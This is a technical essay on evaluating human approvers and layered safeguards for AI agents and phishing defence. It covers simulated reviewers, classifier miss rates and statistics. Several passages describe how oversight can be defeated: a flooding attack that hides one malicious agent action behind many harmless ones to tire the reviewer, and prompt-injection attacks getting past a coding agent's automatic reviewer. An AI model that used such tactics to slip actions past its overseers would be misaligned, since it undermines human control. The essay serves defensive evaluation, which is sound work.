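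The 60 impostor calls need a control condition, such as 60 honest calls from people who are entitled to a reset and can prove it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) uses the same principle for email, showing every participant two harmless messages and three attacks. Like the harmless twins of planted commands, the honest calls should resemble the dangerous ones, with equally awkward stories about lost phones and urgent meetings. The same people should make both kinds of call in random order, so that the approver can't identify impostors by voice.

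Stopping rules protect the workers and everyone else. A caller should end the call if the worker becomes distressed, if a real customer's account is at risk, or once the caller has what they called to get. The whole exercise should stop if staff start responding to it as a real attack. Tu and colleagues had told their university's help desk about their calls, but the journalism school didn't know this and emailed a warning to all its staff within five hours. The telephone office also blocked some of the calls, and the study was later suspended for about 12 hours because of complaints. Someone with the authority to stop the exercise should therefore be reachable throughout.

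Finally, the company should record how far each call gets. The figures below are invented.

| Stage reached | Impostor calls (60) | Honest calls (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker confirms that the account exists | 42 | 58 |
| Worker resets the password | 15 | 54 |
| Worker also resets the second proof of identity | 12 | 54 |
| Both resets are still in place an hour later | 9 | 54 |

At the password stage, workers stop 45 of the 60 impostors (a 75% catch rate) and turn away 6 of the 60 honest callers (a 10% false-alarm rate). But of the 15 workers who reset an impostor's password, 12 also reset the second proof of identity. That step gives little extra protection, probably because the worker has already accepted the caller's story. Requiring a different employee to approve the second reset might help more than another lesson on suspicious callers. The automatic email to the account's owner leads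 someone to reverse only 3 of the 12 complete resets, so the company should also find out whether owners read it.

If the company had counted only the nine final successes, it would know that 15% of the calls worked but not which step to repair. With 60 calls, the 95% confidence interval for that 15% runs from about 7% to 27%. The 15% is also the success rate for a single call, and an attacker can call again. If every call had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one of five calls would succeed 56% of the time. The real chance could be lower if a worker reports the first call and puts colleagues on guard, or higher if the caller learns from each refusal. To measure this, the company can let the red team keep calling about one account until it succeeds, runs out of calls or triggers a warning, and then repeat the campaign with other accounts.

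## Simulated approvers

A simulated approver is a program that stands in for the person who makes the decision. Testers can reset it between runs, whereas a help-desk worker will remember a red team's story, so each repetition of a test on people needs new participants. A simulated approver also costs very little. A company comparing ten rules for deciding which of an agent's commands need approval would need 900 developers to test each rule on 90 of them, and each catch rate would still have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A program can test all ten rules on the same commands thousands of times in an afternoon. Phishing researchers have a similar problem. According to *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), most studies that generate phishing emails with language models still need human participants to find out whether the emails work.

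The simplest simulated approver has a fixed miss rate. It approves, say, 30% of dangerous requests at random, regardless of their content or timing. The estimate of an impostor's chance of succeeding at least once in five calls, given a 15% chance per call, assumed a help-desk worker with a fixed miss rate.

Other simulated approvers let attention vary. A formula can make the miss rate rise with the number of prompts, or a cognitive model can simulate how memories of past requests influence the next decision. The third kind is a language model told to play an approver, which reads each request and can explain its decision. Its explanations make it seem the most lifelike, but they aren't evidence that people would decide the same way.

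### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a formula to ask whether showing a person more requests can make a system less safe. A guard program gives each action an AI agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability *r*, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends only on *ℓ*, the number of reviews so far:

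$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

The reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each review until it reaches a floor of 0.2. If *C* is 25, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × (50 − 25) = 0.5 at the 50th review and reaches the floor at the 65th.

Turan applied this at different thresholds to 125 deliberately difficult actions, 83 of which Turan had labeled dangerous. The dangerous actions let through include those that ran without review.

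| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, reviewing only 64% of the actions would therefore stop about 12 more of the 83 dangerous ones than reviewing them all, because the actions share a queue. If the guard removes a harmless action from the front, every later action moves up a place. The 40 actions on the declining part of the curve each gain 0.02, or 0.8 in total, and two thirds of the actions are dangerous, so the reviewer stops about half a dangerous action more on average. But if the guard mistakenly removes a dangerous action from the front, it removes one the reviewer would certainly have stopped. Cutting the queue helps only while the guard removes mostly harmless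 actions.

This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. If a reviewer stopped half of the dangerous actions they saw, however long the queue, showing them more actions would always stop more dangerous ones. The simulation shows what would happen if people tired in this way, but provides no evidence that they do.

The miss rate also depends on the order of the queue. If the dangerous actions are evenly spread, the formula gives a miss rate of about 52% for the full queue. Turan's figure is 57%, which suggests that more of the dangerous actions came late in the queue. The simulation also assumes that the reviewer never refuses a harmless action, so it can't be used to measure how many false alarms the extra reviews would produce.

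Turan uses the same reviewer to simulate a flooding attack, in which an attacker hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of harmless actions for review, 50 harmless actions use up 44 reviews and the malicious action gets through about 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack never works with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeds 80% of the time under either policy. A red team could try this on people, using the simulation to estimate how many harmless requests to start with.

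The fresh reviewer, who never misses anything, is the least realistic part of the model. Even the exhausted reviewer has a catch rate of 20%, slightly above the rate of about 17% that Anthropic's paid testers had early in a session in their study environment. The testers' rate then fell to about 5%.

The level of the curve can change the decision, although Turan argues that its shape matters more. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions for the first 25 reviews, then declines to 5% by the 65th. If dangerous actions are evenly spread, reviewing everything lets 91% of them through. A perfect guard that sent the reviewer only the 83 dangerous actions would still let 89% through. With Turan's original curve, the same two policies let through 52% and 37%. Choosing the right number of prompts can therefore reduce the share let through by up to 15 percentage points with Turan's reviewer,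 but only two with the weaker one. A company whose approvers resemble the weaker reviewer would do better to add another safeguard than to keep adjusting the threshold.

### Decisions based on remembered emails

Turan's reviewer never reads the requests, so fifty file deletions tire it exactly as much as fifty payments. Cognitive models of phishing do take the content into account. Many of them use instance-based learning, a theory that Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues published in 2003, in which people decide by recalling similar situations and what they did then. The model stores each past email with the decision made about it. When a new email arrives, each stored memory *i* gets an activation *Aᵢ*, which determines how much it influences the decision:

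$$A_i = \ln\sum_j t_j^{-d} + M\sum_k \mathrm{Sim}(v_k, c_k) + \varepsilon_i$$

The first term raises the activation of recent and frequent memories, where *tⱼ* is the time since each encounter and *d* is the rate of forgetting. The second term compares the parts of the remembered email, such as its subject and link, with those of the new one, and *M* sets how much similarity counts. The last term is random noise. The model then averages the remembered decisions, giving more weight to memories with higher activation.

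*Modeling Cognitive Dynamics in End-User Response to Phishing Emails* (Cranford, Lebiere and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an invented employee, Alice, who likes dogs and clicks links only from people she trusts. She ignores an email about dogs from a stranger, then clicks a link in a colleague's email that mentions dogs. An attacker then imitates a colleague and sends her another link about dogs. In 1,000 runs, the model of Alice clicked the stranger's link less than 1% of the time and the attacker's 57% of the time, because the colleague's email had made the attack more familiar.

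The same paper tested the model on 340 people who had each handled 20 emails for a fictional office manager. The model used each person's first ten decisions as its memories and predicted the next ten. Its overall response rate to phishing emails was close to that of the people, at 39.0% compared with 39.7%, but it predicted individual decisions correctly only 63.4% of the time for phishing emails and 58.6% for genuine ones. Always predicting "no response" would have been right about 60% and 52% of the time.

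The model was also worse than people at telling phishing from genuine emails, which a comparison of catch rates alone would not show. It responded to 39.5% of the genuine emails, almost the same share as for phishing, whereas people responded to 47.9% of the genuine ones. If not responding counts as a catch, sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.2 for people and almost zero for the model.

A later version of the model did much better. Cranford, Singh and colleagues, in *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience*, compared it with 298 people who sorted emails before, during and after training. In training, phishing made up a quarter, half or three quarters of the emails. The model's catch rates and false-alarm rates closely followed the people's. For both, more phishing in training led to more catches afterwards but also more false alarms. The model was slightly more sensitive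 than the people were to the frequency of phishing.

Some of this improvement came from adjusting the model to the task. Cranford and colleagues set the rate of forgetting to zero, doubled the weight on similarity, and made the model rely more heavily on its strongest memories. They also gave it equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails to start with, because a more realistic mixture made it classify too many emails as genuine. They had reasons for these choices, but adjusting a model to match people's behaviour does not test whether it can predict new behaviour.

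They then tried the model on a different task, in which 97 people had rated how suspicious emails looked. Its average ratings and the variation between simulated people were both close to the human results. To get the variation right, they had to give each simulated person a different random set of starting memories. This is useful to anyone simulating a team of approvers, because identical simulated people will differ much less than real ones do. They also had to add two extra phishing emails to each set to get the averages right, which makes this a weaker test than it first appears.

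Mehrabi and Rajivan (2026) provide a cleaner test in *Privileged Learning for Instance Representation in Cognitive Models of Phishing Decisions*. Readers in one laboratory study had described what the sender of each email seemed to want, such as an action or a meeting. Mehrabi and Rajivan trained a neural network to predict these descriptions from an email's text, then built 84 memory models, each based on one reader's decisions. The models correctly predicted 73% of decisions in a held-out fifth of the same study's data, but only 62% of 3,840 decisions from a separate study with different people and emails. The first figure alone would therefore overstate how well the models would perform at a new organisation.

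Memory models may be best suited to approvers who click without much thought. The dissertation *Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making using instance based learning* found that they predicted quick, intuitive decisions better than other decisions. Applied to permission prompts, they also predict, unlike Turan's formula, that after fifty harmless deletions an approver should be more likely to accept a dangerous deletion than an equally dangerous request to read a password file. A planted test could check this by showing approvers the same run of prompts, followed by one of the two dangerous requests.

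### Language models playing people

Turan also had three language-model personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, label the 125 actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P*ₒ is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and *P*ₑ is the share expected to agree by chance, given how often the raters use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, if chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 means that about 71% of pairs agreed. Fleiss' version handles more than two raters. Between pairs of personas, the kappas were 0.71 for cautious and compliance, 0.47 for pragmatic and compliance, and 0.42 for cautious and pragmatic.

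Turan takes this as evidence that risky actions have no single correct label. That may be true, but disagreement among the personas is weak evidence for it because Turan chose them to differ. Replacing the pragmatic persona with a second cautious one would probably have raised the kappa without making any action less ambiguous. People who approve commands for a living might agree with each other either more or less often than these personas did.

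The labels do show how much a persona can affect the result. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, although Turan had labelled only 42 as safe, so it must have missed at least 45 of the 83 dangerous ones, or 54%. The cautious persona called 45 actions safe, so its miss rate could be as low as 4%. A catch rate measured with a simulated approver may depend mostly on how the approver's instructions are worded.

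Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared simulated people with real ones much more broadly in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*. They turned 15 published studies of security and privacy into 30 tests of attitudes, behaviour, and whether answers fit together as people's do. Twelve language models played the original participants, and their average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer did not reliably score higher, so the more capable models released since then may not have solved the problem.

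Each behaviour score compares how often simulated people did something under two conditions, such as disclosing a secret on a casual website and on a formal one. The score is 50 if the condition makes no difference. Above 50, it rises with the size of the simulated difference, regardless of the difference in the original study. A simulation that correctly reproduced a difference between 70% and 50% would score only 54, while a score of 95 requires the behaviour to be about 63 times as common in one condition as in the other. A high score may therefore mean that the simulation exaggerated the effect, and the average of about 56 doesn't show how close the models came to the size of the original effects.

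More specific backgrounds made simulated people less realistic in one test and more realistic in another. In the first, they answered a questionnaire that included whether they shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. With backgrounds written for the questionnaire, 754 of 759 chose the highest answer and only one mentioned not having the equipment. With more general descriptions of their attitudes to privacy, 461 chose the highest answer and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. In the second test, simulated people decided whether to give a website their real details. With the general descriptions, almost all gave false details whether or not the site linked to a privacy policy. With backgrounds written for the situation, all 100 gave false details when there was no link, but only 21 did when there was one.

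None of the 30 tests involves phishing or approval prompts, and most are single decisions, so they can't show whether a simulated approver becomes careless after fifty prompts. There is reason to doubt that it would unless told to, because Anthropic's automated check, which also uses a model to read each request, did not get worse as sessions went on. A language model playing an approver could easily behave more like that check than like a developer trying to finish some work. The tester can tell the model to act tired, but then has to find out whether it behaves the way tired people do.

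### Checking a simulation against people

A tester can check a simulated approver by fitting it to one set of human decisions and measuring how well it predicts another. The second set should come from different people facing different requests, because otherwise the model can predict well just from knowing which people are careful or which commands people usually refuse. Before looking at the second set, the tester should stop adjusting the model and state how large an error would be acceptable. If the simulated approver is a language model, the decisions should also be unpublished. Li and colleagues used widely cited or replicated studies, so the models may have learned some of the results in training.

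For example, a company might plant six dangerous requests for each of 120 developers over six months, fit the simulation to 60 of the developers, and use it to predict the decisions of the other 60. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Developers | Simulated approver |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 30% | 31% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 9% |
| Catch rate in the first 20 prompts of a session | 38% | 31% |
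| Catch rate after 50 prompts | 20% | 31% |
| Share who caught none of their six dangerous requests | 35% | 11% |

The overall catch rates are almost identical, but the simulation would mislead the company in other ways. It refuses three times as many harmless requests as the developers do, so it would exaggerate how often asking for approval blocks harmless work. It shows no decline during a session, so the company would see no reason to limit the number of prompts. It also treats everyone as equally careful. If each developer had the same 31% chance of catching each request, 11% would catch none of six. The real figure is 35%, so some developers catch hardly anything while others catch far more than average, which would matter in deciding who should review the riskiest commands.

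The simulation should also outperform a simple baseline, such as a fixed catch rate of 30%. It would do no better than that baseline on any of these measures. Even the agreement on the overall rate is imprecise, because 360 human decisions leave a margin of error of at least five percentage points. Planting six dangerous requests per person may also have made the developers more alert than usual, in which case the simulation would have learned to imitate how people behave during a test.

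A company that wants to use the simulation for a new kind of attack has to validate it on that kind of attack. Malloy, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Users Against Human and GPT-4 Generated Social Engineering Attacks* that phishing emails written jointly by people and GPT-4 were harder to detect than those written by either alone. A simulation fitted to emails written by people might therefore overestimate how well staff would detect the joint ones. Similarly, before using the simulation to choose a new prompt design, the company should check that it correctly predicts the difference between two designs its developers have already used.

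### Using a simulation before validation

A simulated approver can find faults in the test software before a study with developers begins. Its decisions don't need to be realistic for this, so it can be used before anyone has compared them with people's decisions. An approver that approves everything should produce a catch rate of zero, and no planted command should run, even after approval. One that refuses everything should produce a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. One that clicks "don't ask again" at random can reveal whether a planted prompt leaves the agent with permissions it shouldn't have.

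Sensitivity analysis is also sound, provided the tester varies the assumptions widely and reports the full range of results. If one design is safer for every plausible fatigue curve, the company can choose it without knowing which curve is right. If the answer depends on the curve, as it did for the value of reducing the number of prompts, the company knows it needs to measure how fatigue affects its approvers.

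Simulation can help plan that measurement too. If catch rates fall from 17% to 5% during a session, a study needs about 105 people tested early and another 105 tested late to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. If they fall only to 12%, it needs nearly 800 in each group. This calculation needs only a fixed miss rate. A tester can add differences between people to see how much larger a study with several requests per person would have to be. Li and colleagues also consider language models useful for suggesting what might go wrong, as long as experts judge the suggestions.

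An unvalidated simulation can't support a claim that approvers stop 80% of dangerous requests, or show that a gate satisfies Article 14. It also isn't a reliable way to choose between two prompt designs or set a limit on prompts per session. Li and colleagues are particularly cautious about replacing people in safety tests, because their simulated users often applied security rules more strictly than real users do. If a company keeps rewriting its approval prompt until a language model catches 95% of dangerous requests, its developers may still approve requests without reading the prompt.

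## Calculating how often the whole system fails

An approver is usually one of several safeguards, and an organisation needs to know how often a dangerous action gets past all of them. For example, a system might have an AI agent that proposes actions, a classifier (a program that labels each action safe or dangerous) that blocks some of them, and a person who decides on the rest. Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar classifier but runs whatever it allows without asking anyone, so the system in this example has one more safeguard, the person.

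The probability that a dangerous action gets through is

$$M = m_C \times m_{H|C}$$

where *m_C* is the classifier's miss rate and *m_{H|C}* is the person's miss rate on the dangerous actions that the classifier has already missed. A third safeguard, such as a check after approval, would multiply the result by its own miss rate on actions that both the others had missed.

The system's miss rate is the classifier's miss rate multiplied by the person's miss rate on the actions the classifier missed. The usual mistake is to use the person's miss rate on all dangerous actions instead. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of dangerous actions and the person, tested alone, misses 20%. Multiplying the two gives 2%. But the classifier lets through the actions that look harmless, which are probably also the ones people find hardest to catch. If the person misses 70% of those, the system's miss rate is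 7%. Phishing drills that skip the mail filter have the same fault, because they test people on emails the filter might have blocked.

An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs gives a real example. It tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran without restrictions in the coding agent Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded. With Codex's automatic reviewer switched on, 5.83% succeeded. The reviewer therefore let through about 31% of the attacks that got past the model (5.83 ÷ 19.03). OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer, so these figures may be out of date.

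To measure a person's conditional miss rate, a tester can run the classifier over a large pool of dangerous requests and plant only those it allows. If it misses 11%, the tester needs about 900 requests to end up with 100. Running the classifier takes little effort, but filtering this way makes labelling mistakes a bigger problem. Suppose 2% of the 900 are really harmless, and the classifier correctly allows them all. Those 18 requests will be about one in six of the roughly 115 it allows, and an approver who also allows them will seem to have missed dangerous requests. Someone should therefore recheck the labels after the classifier has run.

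The tester also has to repeat the measurement when the classifier changes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode for Anthropic, which then strengthened it. On a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old miss rate on that set was 12%, the new one would be about 8%, and nearly a quarter of the remaining misses would be attacks that the old version had stopped. An approver's results on the old version's misses might not apply to the new mix of misses.

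### Rebuilding Anthropic's joint table

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers allows a rough calculation of how often the whole system fails, because auto mode judged the same commands as the testers. Subtracting the published counts from one another gives the rest of the full table.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
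| **Auto mode allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 13.6% of all the commands but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those that auto mode allowed. If the testers' decisions had been independent of auto mode's, about 100 commands (116 × 910/1,053) would have got past both. The actual number was 110, or 10.4% of all the commands. Independent decisions would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, provided the commands were varied enough to count as separate pieces of evidence.

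Assuming that the person and the classifier miss commands independently gives nearly the right miss rate for the whole system here, but only because the testers missed so much anyway. The estimate of the person's contribution is much less accurate. Under independence, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they caught 6. Adding such a person after the classifier would lower the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

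These testers were not working behind a classifier, and approvers in a layered system might behave differently. They would see dangerous commands about a ninth as often, and people tend to miss more of what they rarely see. They might also relax because they knew software had already checked the command. But an approver who knows that only the subtle cases are left might look harder. The 5.2% is also imprecise, since 6 out of 116 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

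### Adding up the routes

The formula covers only actions that pass through every safeguard in order. Real systems usually have other routes, and the total is the sum over all of them:

$$M_{\text{total}} = \sum_r s_r\, m_r$$

Here *s_r* is the share of dangerous actions that take route *r*, and *m_r* is the miss rate on that route. If 1% of dangerous actions run under a rule that skips every check, the system's miss rate is at least 1%, however good the classifier and approver are.

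An approver who can overrule the classifier may let through dangerous commands that it blocked. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude sometimes asks the user for permission to go ahead. If it asked about 5% of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, and users approved them as often as the testers did, another 40 commands would get through, raising the total from 110 to 150. Users would probably be more careful if they knew that a check had just blocked the command, so 40 may be too high. Anthropic has largely closed this route for some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To run one of these, users have to leave auto mode or type the command themselves.

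Failure routes left out of the calculation matter most when the calculated miss rate is tiny. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, suggest never setting the probability of a single human error below one in 100,000. They note that a man in his forties has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a heart attack in any given hour, so a calculated error rate of one in a million leaves out something about as likely as the error. In a calculation for an AI agent, the omission is more likely to be a classifier outage or a forgotten permission rule.

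### When a second person checks the first

Some organisations require two people to approve a risky request. Few have a joint table of the pair's decisions, so they have to estimate how often the second person will repeat the first one's mistake.

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives the example of a worker who has to reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance. The system works if either valve is open. The chance of forgetting each valve is 1 in 100, so if the two errors were independent, the worker would forget both 1 time in 10,000. But someone who forgets the first valve may be certain to forget its neighbour, in which case the chance of forgetting both is 1 in 100.

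Their method has five levels of dependence. The table shows the formulas from the final 1983 edition, as reproduced in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026). In the formulas, *k* is the second person's ordinary miss rate. The last two columns assume that each person misses 20% when working alone.

| Dependence | Second person's miss rate after the first has missed | With *k* = 20% | Both miss |
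|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

The formulas are easier to understand as reductions in the second person's catch rate. After the first person has missed something, the second keeps their usual catch rate at zero dependence, but loses a twentieth of it at low dependence, a seventh at moderate, half at high, and all of it at complete dependence.

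Two people's misses can be dependent even if neither person influences the other. Suppose half of the dangerous requests are easy, and each person misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard, and each misses 35%. Each person misses 20% overall. Even if they judge each request independently, they will both miss 6.25% of the requests, which is close to the figure for moderate dependence. If the display hides the danger completely, as in the "cargo build" example, a second person reading the same prompt will catch almost nothing that the first missed.

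The evidence for the formulas is weak. Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that much of their handbook rests on their own judgement, and advise analysts to use measured conditional probabilities where they have them. Yang and Park report that the numbers had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from the errors of students operating a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, where 5% would be low dependence and 50% high. But one of the two estimates of 100% came from a single student who failed both actions, and the other from two students. They also assumed that each action had a basic failure rate of 0.1%, because the observed rates might already include dependence on earlier mistakes. Assuming such a low rate can make a difficult step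 look dependent. For one pair they estimated 53% dependence, but students failed the second action about a third of the time overall. If that were the basic failure rate, the estimate would fall to 30%. The experiment also tested one person performing two actions, not one person checking another.

Their equation can be applied to the commands that auto mode allowed. Testers caught 5.2% of those, compared with 13.6% of all the commands, a drop of 62%. That is a larger drop than the formula for high dependence assumes, but testers caught so few commands that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 20% to 85%.

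Without measurements, analysts have to choose a level of dependence, and the guides give different starting points. Swain and Guttmann, who were considering individual steps, call zero dependence between a worker and a checker most unusual. Whaley and colleagues, who were considering whole tasks, treat independence as normal and ask analysts to give a reason for assuming dependence, such as a mistaken belief that carries over from one task to the next. Because of this difference in scope, their positions are closer than they seem. Two people approving the same prompt are closer to Swain and Guttmann's case. Whaley and colleagues also expect dependence when a checker looks over a trusted colleague's shoulder without using a form.

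A company can first check whether a second approver would be worth the cost at high dependence and at zero dependence. If the answer is the same at both, the exact level doesn't matter. Otherwise, the company should measure dependence by giving both people the same planted requests. If the second person normally sees that a colleague has already approved the request, the test should show that too.

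### How precise the figures are

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of studies. The interval is about 11.6% to 15.8% for the 143 catches among 1,053 testers, and about 9% to 12% for the 110 commands that both the testers and auto mode missed. These intervals account only for random sampling variation, not for whether the study environment made people careless or whether the commands resembled real attacks.

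If each safeguard's miss rate comes from a separate study, the tester can calculate an upper limit for each rate and multiply the limits to get one for the whole system. With two safeguards, if each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, their product holds with at least 95% confidence. The second study must use requests that got past the first safeguard.

A system that passes every test can also still have misses. Showing with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5% takes 59 tests without a miss, the same number as for a single approver. Dividing three by the target miss rate gives the approximate number of tests needed. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a miss, which is usually practical for software but not for people.

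All of this assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose 20 approvers each take 10 tests. If some are reliably careful and others reliably careless, the tenth test of the same person reveals less than a first test of someone new. With *n* people, *t* tests each, and a correlation *ρ* between one person's results, the equivalent number of independent tests is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n\,t}{1 + (t-1)\rho}$$

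A correlation of 0 means that everyone has the same chance of catching a request, and 1 means that each person either always catches requests or always misses them. At 0.2, the 200 tests give about as much information as 71 independent tests. For a catch rate near 50%, that widens the margin of error from 7 percentage points to nearly 12. More tests on the same 20 people would help only a little, because at this correlation no number of them can give more information than 100 independent tests.

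Testing the same request repeatedly causes the same problem as testing the same person repeatedly. Anthropic tested each person once, but doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only 20, and results for the same command had a correlation of 0.05, the 1,053 tests would give as much information as about 294 independent ones. The interval for the catch rate would then run from about 9.7% to 17.5%.

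In the similarly structured prompt-injection evaluation, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If every attempt were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If the ten runs of each scenario always came out the same way, there would be only 72 separate tests and the limit would be about 4%. Either limit applies to the whole system, and the low rate is probably due mostly to the models, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded even without auto mode. So few attacks succeeded without auto mode that the evaluation can't show how many it would stop.

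### From a miss rate to failures per year

To find the expected number of failures, multiply the number of requests per year (*N*) by the base rate (*b*) and the system's miss rate:

$$\text{expected failures per year} = N \times b \times M$$

The payments team from the earlier example handles 200,000 requests a year, about 20 of them dangerous. The results differ greatly between systems when calculated with the rates from Anthropic's experiment.

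| Safeguards | Miss rate | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Approver alone | 86.4% | 17.3 |
| Classifier alone | 11.0% | 2.2 |
| Classifier, then approver | 10.4% | 2.1 |

The approver behind the classifier prevents about one failure every nine years. If reading each prompt takes eight seconds, as in Yan's experiment, the team would spend about 440 hours a year on approvals. The team would do better to require approval only for a few irreversible actions, or to spend the time on another safeguard. A more careful approver who caught 80% of what the classifier missed would prevent nearly two failures a year, which could change this conclusion.

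An extra safeguard also adds false alarms. If the classifier blocks 1% of harmless actions and the approver refuses 2% of the rest, the system stops about 3%, or nearly 6,000 a year.

The base rate, the number of dangerous requests a year, is often the least certain number. The full system would let through about 0.5 requests a year if there were 5 dangerous ones, and about 10 if there were 100. That twentyfold range is far wider than the uncertainty in the measured miss rate, so the team would learn more by investigating past incidents than by running another thousand tests.

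The miss rate should also reflect the mix of dangerous requests the team expects. Suppose the system misses 5% of careless deletions and 60% of malicious scripts. A test with equal numbers of each would give a miss rate of 32.5%, or 6.5 failures from 20 dangerous requests. If 15 of the 20 are careless deletions and 5 are malicious scripts, the expected number of failures is 3.75.

The number of failures will vary from year to year around the average of 2.1. If failures happen independently, the team has about a 12% chance of a year with none, even if the system hasn't improved. If one attacker sends many similar requests in a week, failures will cluster, so more years will have none and the bad years will have more than independence would predict.

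### Qualifying a person and an AI system together

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a way to test whether a person and an AI system together meet a reliability target. Their framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), comes from the AI company Scale AI. In the version they tested, the AI finishes a case and states how confident it is. Cases above a confidence threshold go through automatically, and a person reviews the others. The reliability of the combination is

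$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

where *c* is the share of cases accepted automatically, *a* is the AI's success rate on those cases, and *a_h* is the success rate on the cases a person reviews.

READY uses one set of cases to find the threshold that meets the target with the least human review. It then freezes the threshold and tests it on a second set. The combination qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is above the target. If someone changes the threshold after seeing these results, the test has to be repeated on new cases. When the same case appears several times, or several cases come from the same patient or customer, the calculation has to treat them as a group.

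Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 AI systems that audited patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used 375 cases to choose each threshold and another 375 to test it, with a target of 76% correct.

| AI system | Correct when working alone | Cases sent to a person | Estimated reliability together | Lower limit | Qualified |
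|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review, mainly because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. GLM-5.2's estimate was just above the target, but the evidence was too weak to support it. Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that beat the target by five percentage points on the first set, to allow for lucky results. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

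The weakness is that Chatrath and colleagues assumed human reviewers would get 90% of the reviewed cases right, without measuring it. This matters most for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which qualified only by sending every case to a person, so its 90% reliability is just the assumed figure. The framework also reports the reviewer accuracy each combination needs to qualify: 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna, the last only one percentage point below the assumed accuracy. A company could use these figures as targets when it tests its own reviewers. It should test them on the cases the AI sends them, which Chatrath and colleagues note may be harder than average.

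READY also needs changes before it can assess an approver who guards against rare dangers, because a system that approves everything would score almost perfectly. The company should set separate targets for dangerous and harmless requests, or use READY's optional limit on severe failures.

The calculation also depends on when the person intervenes. In the medical audit, the person reviewed finished work, so the researchers could try different thresholds on saved results. But an approver who refuses a coding agent's command changes what the agent does next. Chatrath and colleagues say that testing this kind of oversight requires running or simulating the whole process for each policy, which they leave to future work.

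### Checking the calculation with an end-to-end test

A small end-to-end test can show whether the calculation has left something out. The tester first writes down the predicted number of failures, then sends perhaps 60 dangerous requests through the system as people normally use it, with their own permission rules and every safeguard on. Each request should be new to the classifier and, if possible, go to a different approver. The tester can use fake keys and a destination they control to see whether an action succeeded without putting anything real at risk.

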